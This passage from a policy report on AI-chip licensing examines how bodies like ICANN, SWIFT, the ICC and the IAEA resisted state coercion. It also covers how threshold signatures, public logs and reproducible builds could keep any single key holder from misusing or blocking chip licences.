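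PTI promises an emergency replacement "within a reasonable time" if someone compromises the key. It has never had to do this, and an emergency replacement would probably break many more systems than the planned change did. Resolver operators have strong protection because they choose which root key to trust. If a government took over ICANN's key, the operators could agree on another signer and install its public key. Switching would be slow and messy, but the possibility gives Washington a reason to leave the key alone. Owners of governed chips could not switch to another signer.

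### Why ICANN refused Ukraine

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .su and the Cyrillic domain .рф. He also asked it to help revoke the certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russia was using its websites to spread propaganda and disinformation.

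Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN works to keep the internet running and has no authority to levy sanctions. Its policies do not let it disconnect a country's domain because another government asks. ICANN does not issue website certificates, so it could not have revoked them. It is one of twelve organisations that run the root servers, so it could have shut down only its own machines. He added that people need broad access to the internet to get reliable information, and that taking sides would destroy trust in ICANN as a neutral coordinator.

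ICANN had the technical means to grant the main request. PTI checks changes to the root zone and Verisign makes them, so together they could have deleted .ru. A rule prevented this. PTI processes changes to a country's entry when the manager of that domain asks for them, and Russia's manager had not asked.

But Ukraine could not punish ICANN for refusing, and the United States did not back the request. In April 2022 the US Treasury instead issued a general licence that let companies continue to provide Russia with internet services, including domain registration. The refusal therefore shows only that ICANN could resist a government with no power over it. We don't know how ICANN would respond to a US sanctions order against .ru, but as a California corporation it would have little legal ground for refusing one.

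### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative of banks that carries payment instructions between banks, gave way under much heavier pressure. A bank without access to SWIFT can still move money across borders, but slowly and expensively.

In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT and its directors with sanctions if they kept serving certain Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited the service for Iranian banks on its own sanctions list. SWIFT is based in Belgium, an EU member, so it was legally bound to obey, and it disconnected about 30 banks. Its chief executive called the step extraordinary and unprecedented. SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

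The second disconnection is more worrying for a chip authority, because SWIFT's host opposed it. President Trump left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and brought back US sanctions. The EU wanted to keep the agreement, and in August it extended a law to forbid European companies from complying with those sanctions. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT could face sanctions itself. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks a few days later. It called this regrettable and said it had acted for the stability of the global financial system.

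SWIFT's owners had strong reasons to avoid a conflict with the United States. Its members elect its directors, most of whom are executives at large banks that need access to dollars. Iranian banks were members too, but there were far too few of them to affect a vote. If a cooperative of chip owners ran a licensing body, its largest members would be in a similar position, because they would be cloud companies that buy American chips.

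After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, which held copies of European messages. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe could stay there. The move put those records out of reach of a US subpoena, but it did not protect SWIFT in 2018, when the US government threatened the company rather than demanding its data.

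### The International Criminal Court under sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, supports it, and a treaty protects its premises and officials from Dutch legal process. In November 2024 the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump authorised US sanctions against court officials, starting with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of that year the United States, which is not a member of the court, had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

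These sanctions freeze officials' assets in the United States and forbid Americans to provide services to those officials. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and British bank accounts, and that lawyers had warned the court's American staff that they could be arrested if they went home. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, later said that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that he also had trouble with banks in Europe.

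Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan's email. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". Microsoft's statements could both be true if the court's own staff switched off his account to protect the rest, but no public account has settled who did it. Either way, the prosecutor of an international court lost his email because of a sanction on him personally, and his host state could not prevent it.

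The court reduced its exposure afterwards. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. An authority for AI chips would have a harder time finding substitutes, because it would license mostly American chips and might rely on American HSMs and cloud services to issue the licences.

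The sanctions had not achieved their main purpose by the end of 2025, since the warrant for Netanyahu was still in force. Seventy-nine states had issued a statement supporting the ICC, and its judges had kept working despite considerable personal hardship. SWIFT's directors, by contrast, gave in to a threat before Washington had acted on it. One difference is that an ICC judge who upholds a warrant is doing the court's job, whereas SWIFT's directors would have had to risk their own banks for a few Iranian customers.

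States also try to place agents in international bodies. In 2022 the Dutch authorities turned back a Russian military intelligence officer who had obtained an internship at the International Criminal Court under a false Brazilian identity. A chip authority that recruited from all its member states would have to assume that some applicants worked for their governments, and it would have less power than a national agency to investigate them.

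### The IAEA inspects but has no switch

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, attach seals and install cameras. If they find a breach, the agency's board of 35 states can vote by majority to report it to the UN Security Council, but nobody at the agency can switch off a reactor.

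A state that wants to escape IAEA oversight has to remove the agency's inspectors, and other states notice. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency of supplying a pretext and suspended cooperation in July, so inspectors could no longer confirm how much highly enriched uranium it had or where it was. The agency's reports can have serious consequences even though it can't enforce anything, which gives states a reason to pressure it over what it writes.

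They can also apply financial pressure. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and in 1982 it stopped taking part for several months after member states rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. But even a state that fully controlled the agency could not use it to cut off another country's electricity.

The IAEA does control one thing that states may need, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for making reactor fuel. A member can buy from it if its usual supplier cuts it off for non-commercial reasons and it meets certain conditions, including compliance with inspections. No country is known to have used the reserve. For chips, the equivalent would be a spare licence key that the international body could use when a national signer refused, without good cause, to renew a licence. The body could then protect an owner from political pressure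 but could not shut down anyone's chips, though the spare key would still be a target for theft.

### Should a chip body verify, veto or stop?

An international body with the power to verify would do for data centres roughly what the IAEA does for reactors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states can assess one another's compliance with an agreement. The researchers judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have checked, where software could examine evidence without revealing secrets. A powerful state that corrupted the body could obtain a false report or perhaps some of those secrets, but the chips would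 keep running.

With a veto, the body would have to sign before something new could happen, such as a very large training run or a change to the rules on the chips. A state that controlled the body could hold back a rival's next model and might let its own through, but it could not take away services that people already used. A power to stop existing services, through licences that expire, would put the body in SWIFT's position. A government could demand that it let a whole country's licences lapse, which would affect hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories.

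ICANN's best defence was that it had no authority to do what Ukraine asked. A verifier could say the same to a government that wanted a rival's chips switched off, but a licensing body could not, because its job would include refusing some applicants, and any dispute would be over which ones. A treaty could limit refusals to specific cases, such as missing chips or owners who reject inspection. A coercing state would then have to get the body to lie about the facts, which staff from other countries might notice and resist.

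A body limited to verification can only report a violation, perhaps too late for other states to respond. But rivals might reject anything stronger. Aarne and Petrie expect that a bloc would not accept the other's processor for enforcing rules on its chips, because the maker could use hidden flaws in the licence check to restrict them. One of their solutions is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. This keeps either side from cheating alone, but a side that had hidden a way to make its own processor give a different output might be able to shut the device down.

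### How much four bodies can tell us

In these cases, who applied the pressure seems to have mattered more than whether the body was international. ICANN, a Californian company, turned down a government that had no hold over it. SWIFT had members all over the world and a host that wanted it to resist, but it gave way to a government that could cut its owners off from dollars. A chip authority would most likely face pressure from the United States or China, which have the most chips and the most to offer or withhold.

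Support from the host state seems to help against demands made through its own courts and police, but much less against foreign sanctions. The Netherlands could protect the ICC's building but not its officials' bank accounts. The European law against complying with US sanctions did not stop SWIFT from complying. These are only two cases, and the United States was the sanctioning state in both, so the pattern may not hold for sanctions by a country whose currency and software the rest of the world needs less.

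An international body also seems safer from coercion when its users can leave and its rules give it nothing to withhold. Of the bodies discussed here, only ICANN has users with a realistic way out, because resolver operators could replace its key. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor, so a government would gain nothing by pressing it to do so. Nobody can tell how much of ICANN's resilience came from these features and how much from the US government's lack of interest in deleting Russia's .ru domain.

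The sample is also skewed towards conflicts that became public, since it would miss any official who quietly refused or agreed to a government's request. None of the four was set up to hold a key that can stop other people's machines, so their experience doesn't directly show how well a chip authority with that power would resist coercion.

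## Can the power to sign be divided so that no single holder can misuse it?

Even if an international body holds the signing key, thieves need to steal only one key and states need to coerce only one office. M-of-N signing divides the power by requiring at least M of N key holders to take part in each signature. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can sign together, but two cannot. The officers who unlock the internet's root key follow a similar rule, but they only control access to one complete key. Alternatively, each holder can have a separate key, or a share of a key that nobody ever sees whole.

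### Several separate signatures

The simpler arrangement gives each holder a complete private key. The chip stores all N public keys and the number M. The holders sign the same licence independently, and the chip's owner loads the licence with their signatures attached. The chip must then check three things:

- Each signature matches one of the stored public keys.
- All the signatures cover the same licence.
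- The signatures come from at least M different holders.

Checking that each signature comes from a different holder is easy to get wrong. Until a fix in 2020, the main software for The Update Framework, a system for signing software updates, counted two signatures from one key as if two holders had signed. Someone with one stolen key could therefore reach the required number of signatures by signing repeatedly.

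Separate signatures leave a record of who approved what. If inspectors find a smuggled chip running on a licence signed by three states, they know which three keys to investigate. But the list of holders is stored on the chip, so replacing a holder means changing every chip in use.

### One signature made from shares

The toy RSA example from the start of the report can show how two people make one signature. The private key was 7, and signing the fingerprint 4 gave the signature 16. Suppose the key is split into 3 and 4, which add up to 7, and each holder has one of these numbers. The first holder raises the fingerprint to the 3rd power to get 64, then divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The second raises it to the 4th power to get 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 33. Anyone can then multiply 31 by 25 to get 775 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of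 16. This is the same signature as before, although neither holder used the full key.

A key split between two holders needs both of them every time. To let any M of N holders sign, designers use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, a straight line can start at the secret, 7, and rise by 2 at each step, passing through 9, 11 and 13. Three holders each get one of those three points. Any two of them can trace the line back to 7, but a holder with only one point could draw a line back to any number. A threshold of three uses a curve that takes three points to fix, and higher thresholds follow the same pattern. Real schemes use remainders of very large numbers, so that a single share gives no hint of the secret.

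Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify how to sign with such shares without ever reassembling the key. A coordinator, who needs no share, runs two rounds:

- Each participating holder picks fresh random numbers, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator commitments, which are values that fix the numbers without revealing them.
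- The coordinator sends everyone the message and all the commitments. Each holder returns a partial signature, and the coordinator adds these up.

The line through 7 shows why adding the holders' results works. In this kind of signature, the signer multiplies the private key by a number that depends on the message. If that number is 10, a single owner of the key would get 7 × 10 = 70. If the holders of 9 and 13 sign instead, the protocol gives them weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which depend only on who is taking part. One holder computes 1.5 × 9 × 10 = 135 and the other computes −0.5 × 13 × 10 = −65, which add up to 70. Each holder also adds their random numbers to hide their share, and the chip uses the commitments to account for these numbers.

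The chip stores one public key and checks one signature, as it would for a single signer. Some FROST signatures pass the checks for Ed25519, a common signature type, so a chip that already supports Ed25519 would need no changes. Petrie's off-switch circuits check a different type, ECDSA, and would need a redesign or a more complicated protocol.

This simplicity means the chip can't tell which holders signed, or whether anyone divided the key at all. Connolly and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover how the shares are created. A trusted dealer can make the key and hand out the shares, but a dealer who kept a copy could sign alone for as long as the chips lasted. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. They can also later issue new shares of the same key to a different group without changing the chips, though former holders who had secretly kept M old shares between them could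 still sign.

FROST also needs every holder chosen for a run to finish it honestly. If one of three refuses to sign, the run fails, and the coordinator has to start again with a replacement. The coordinator can identify a holder who sends a bad partial signature.

### Simmons and the test-ban sensors

Long before anyone proposed licences for AI chips, arms-control researchers faced the problem of a key that neither side could be trusted to hold alone. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes an idea from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons. If the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests, each might install seismometers in the other's territory to detect underground explosions. The host country would want to read all the data, in case the device was also being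 used to spy, and the installing country would want proof that the host had not substituted false readings.

In Simmons's design, a tamper-proof module inside the seismometer signed each block of readings. Both countries could read the data and check the signature, but the host could not forge it because it did not have the private key.

However, the country that built the module might have kept a copy of the key. It could then fake the record of an explosion, and the host could dismiss a genuine record as a fake. A neutral country could not tell which of them was right. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposed joining two or more authentication channels, so that each country had to trust only the part it had contributed. Nobody could then forge a reading undetectably unless all the parties colluded, and outsiders could be confident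 in the result. No country could weaken the others' confidence by acting alone, for example by publishing its own key.

N-of-N signing requires every holder's signature, which suits a sensor whose data two countries must sign. If one country interfered with its part, the signed data would stop and the other would have grounds for suspicion. This scheme suits a chip less well, because the same interference would stop the chip and any service running on it.

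Test-ban monitoring later involved many more countries. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures for the treaty's monitoring system. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed a way to manage the keys.

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an international monitoring body built such a system from 1999. They do not name the body, but the sensors they describe in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere fit the nuclear test-ban monitoring network. The designers rejected threshold cryptography because researchers had shown that some schemes of the time let a small group forge signatures, or let one dishonest participant learn the whole key. The signature standard that many member governments preferred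 also had no practical threshold version.

The body divided the approval rather than the signing key. Several officers had to agree before a server issued a certificate for a station's key, but the server signed with one complete key, so the division depended on the server's software and operators. The designers also wanted to require more than one person to issue each command to the stations, but had not yet put that into effect.

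When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. Staff who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the extra procedures and computing. Those who didn't understand it tended to find the burden excessive. The body could draw on motivated people and the resources of many governments. A chip authority might have both, but it would handle far more requests.

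### Forgery against blockage

In a scheme where any M of N holders can sign, a forger needs to compromise M of them. Blocking a signature takes N−M+1 refusals, because that leaves only M−1 holders willing to sign. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both numbers are three. Raising M makes signatures harder to forge but easier to block.

Suppose signing requires any three of five holders, and each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised by theft, bribery or coercion over some period. There are ten ways to pick three holders out of five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances of four and five gives a 0.12% chance that enough holders are compromised to misuse the power to sign. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these risks for a chip authority.

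| Scheme | Compromised holders needed to forge | Refusals needed to block | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

On these assumptions, a 3-of-5 scheme is much less likely than a single holder to allow a forgery or be blocked. A 5-of-5 scheme almost rules out forgery but would be blocked 41% of the time. With less careful holders, each having a 20% chance of compromise, the 3-of-5 scheme would have a 5.8% chance of forgery, slightly worse than one careful holder at 5%.

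The best row depends on what the signature does. The 1-of-5 row matches Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that any one major state could sign an operating licence. This makes it almost impossible to block a licence, but a smuggler would need a signature from only the most careless or corruptible of the five states. For rule changes, Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity, which makes new rules slow to agree and lets the state most willing to take risks veto them.

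Designers could also make a blockage less harmful. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset" that a chip would fall back on when its current rules expired. It would still allow small computations and perhaps let approved models run, but it would block frontier research. A hospital's software might then keep running during a dispute between the holders. Aarne and Petrie expect this ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions.

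### Holders who answer to the same master

The table assumes that the holders are independent, and that assumption matters more than the exact values of M and N. If three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme answer to one state and always act together, one order is enough to forge or block a signature, and the chances return to 5% and 10%, the same as for a single holder. If two of the five answer to one state, the scheme performs like 2-of-3, and the chance of forgery is about six times the table's figure for 3-of-5.

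The Ronin network, which handled cryptocurrency for players of an online game, required signatures from five validators, but one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to an organisation connected with the game, which had once allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody had withdrawn the permission. In March 2022 hackers broke into Sky Mavis, obtained all five signatures and stole about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

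In 1993 the US government planned to divide the keys to the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose built-in back door CNAS cites as a warning. Each chip had a key that investigators could use to decrypt calls made on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to hold one component and an office of the Treasury the other, and investigators with legal authority would collect both. A thief or corrupt clerk at one agency could not have decrypted calls with that agency's component alone. But both departments answered to the same president, so the split did little to protect anyone from a decision by the government itself, and foreign customers had even less reason to be reassured by it.

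If the key holders were in Washington, London, Ottawa, Canberra and Wellington, a chip owner in China would probably count their five governments as one because they share intelligence so closely. Holders can also be linked by finance or equipment. US sanctions persuaded SWIFT's directors to act against their own host's wishes, and could put similar pressure on foreign key holders who need access to dollars. If all five holders used the same model of hardware security module, one flaw in it could compromise all of them.

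The strongest states may also insist on a veto. Suppose the United States and China must both sign, together with at least one of three other states. With the same inputs, the chance of forgery falls to 0.036%, but the chance of blockage rises to 19%, almost entirely because of the two vetoes. Each government could block rules it disliked, but if licences worked the same way, it could also stop everyone's chips.

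### What all the holders can get wrong together

Dividing a key does not help if every holder approves the same harmful request. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though the transfer needed several people's signatures. The hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had tampered with the software the signers used to view transactions, so the signers believed they were approving a routine transfer. Fox Tempest's fake identities might likewise fool five licence offices that all relied on the same database to check applicants.

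To avoid this, each holder would have to examine requests on its own equipment, using information it had gathered itself. That is practical for a few firmware releases a year. Petrie's off-switch design requires 23,000 signatures a second, so each holder could only run a server that applied rules automatically. Three such servers would still make theft harder if different people ran them, but no official would review individual licences.

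A faulty check on the device can defeat the protection gained by dividing a key among several holders. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found such a fault in the Clipper chip. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to decrypt the call. The receiving chip tested this block with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took under an hour on average. The user could then hold an encrypted conversation that the government's keys could not unlock, without stealing anything from either agency.

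The manufacturer could also build in an extra public key, either its own or one a government ordered it to add, and the chip would then accept signatures that none of the holders had made. Taking apart sample chips, as Petrie proposes, would help against this. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could nest several tamper-resistant enclosures so that each bloc trusted at least one layer. But an enclosure only protects a chip from tampering after assembly, so the blocs would still need to inspect what the factory had put inside.

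### Public logs of everything signed

A public log can expose an unauthorized signature, and website certificates are already logged for this reason. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and produced a false certificate for Google's sites that was used to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new website certificates to come with evidence that a log has accepted them.

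These logs combine the fingerprints of their entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains. Changing or deleting any entry changes that final fingerprint, which the log's operator signs. To prove that one entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about twenty fingerprints, one for each level, which a device can use to recalculate the final one.

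An AI chip could refuse any firmware that arrived without proof of a published entry. A thief with the firmware key would then have to publish an entry for the altered version before any chip would run it. The same would apply if a state secretly ordered a signer to approve special firmware for one customer, even if the signer was under a gag order. The proof could travel with the firmware on a memory stick, so the chip would not need a network connection.

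Licences could be logged the same way, with only their fingerprints shown, so that outsiders could count them without learning who owned the chips. If the log listed 100,000 more licences than the authority had issued, someone else would have to be using the key. This would also cover disconnected chips, without an inspector having to visit.

A log can reveal misuse but not prevent it, and it adds another signing key that could be stolen or used under coercion. The log's operator might also show a chip one version of the log and the public another. To prevent this, the chip can require at least M of N independent witnesses to countersign each version. The log also helps only if customers and the other key holders check it for firmware that nobody has explained.

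### Reproducible builds and separate powers

Holders reviewing firmware need to know that the binary they are signing came from the source code they have read. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had tampered with the process that the US company SolarWinds used to compile its software. SolarWinds signed the result, and nearly 18,000 customers installed it. A reproducible build lets different people compile the same source code and get identical files. Each holder could then compile the firmware on its own computers and refuse to sign if the result differed from the binary it had been given.

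Compilers often write the date or the location of a file into the program they produce, so builds of the same code can differ until developers remove these details. Holders would also need the source code, which Nvidia does not fully publish and might be reluctant to show to engineers from rival states. Crawford and Chadwick describe a compromise in which some contractors deposited their code in escrow, so the monitoring body could review it if necessary.

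A matching build does not prove that the source code is harmless. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, although its specification was public. They think rival states would find such a flaw more easily if they designed the system together and had to justify each choice to one another.

An authority can also set a different threshold and choose different holders for each power. The firmware key needs the strictest arrangement, because new firmware could remove the checks on everything else. The chip could require signatures from the vendor and four out of five approvers, so that the vendor could not override the approvers with its own update. However, two reluctant approvers could then delay a security fix that every data centre needed. Licences could have a lower threshold, but if the same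 five offices held the shares of both keys, an intruder or a state that had compromised or coerced enough of them to use one key would already have many of the shares needed for the other.

### Can holders share a quantum-resistant key?

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key built into a chip, so an attacker would not need to compromise any of the holders. FROST, RSA and ECDSA are all vulnerable. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but chips sold today may still be running when somebody does.

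NIST published standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. The main one, ML-DSA, produces signatures that are harder to divide among several signers than the kind FROST produces. An ML-DSA signer tests each attempted signature and discards any that would reveal something about the private key. The test depends on the whole key, so holders with only shares have to carry it out together without revealing those shares. Another of the standards, SLH-DSA, is also hard to divide because it uses hash functions, which leave no partial results that holders could simply add up. Researchers have published threshold versions of ML-DSA, some for small groups, but these are newer and less widely tested than FROST. As of 4 December 2026, no finished standard for threshold ML-DSA is publicly known.

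Separate signatures avoid the problem because each holder signs in the ordinary way. But an ML-DSA signature at the middle security level takes up 3,309 bytes, against 64 for Ed25519, so three would add about 10 kilobytes to each licence. That is trivial for a monthly licence, but Petrie's two billion licences a day would require about 20 terabytes of signatures.

Petrie wants some of the security blocks on each chip to be quantum-resistant, and notes that experts are still reviewing the new public-key methods. His blocks that check for a shared secret have no public key to attack, but anyone who holds a block's secret can issue licences for it without anyone else's approval. The authority could give each holder the secrets for a different group of blocks, so that the chip would need a licence from every holder. With five holders, this brings back the 41% chance of blockage.
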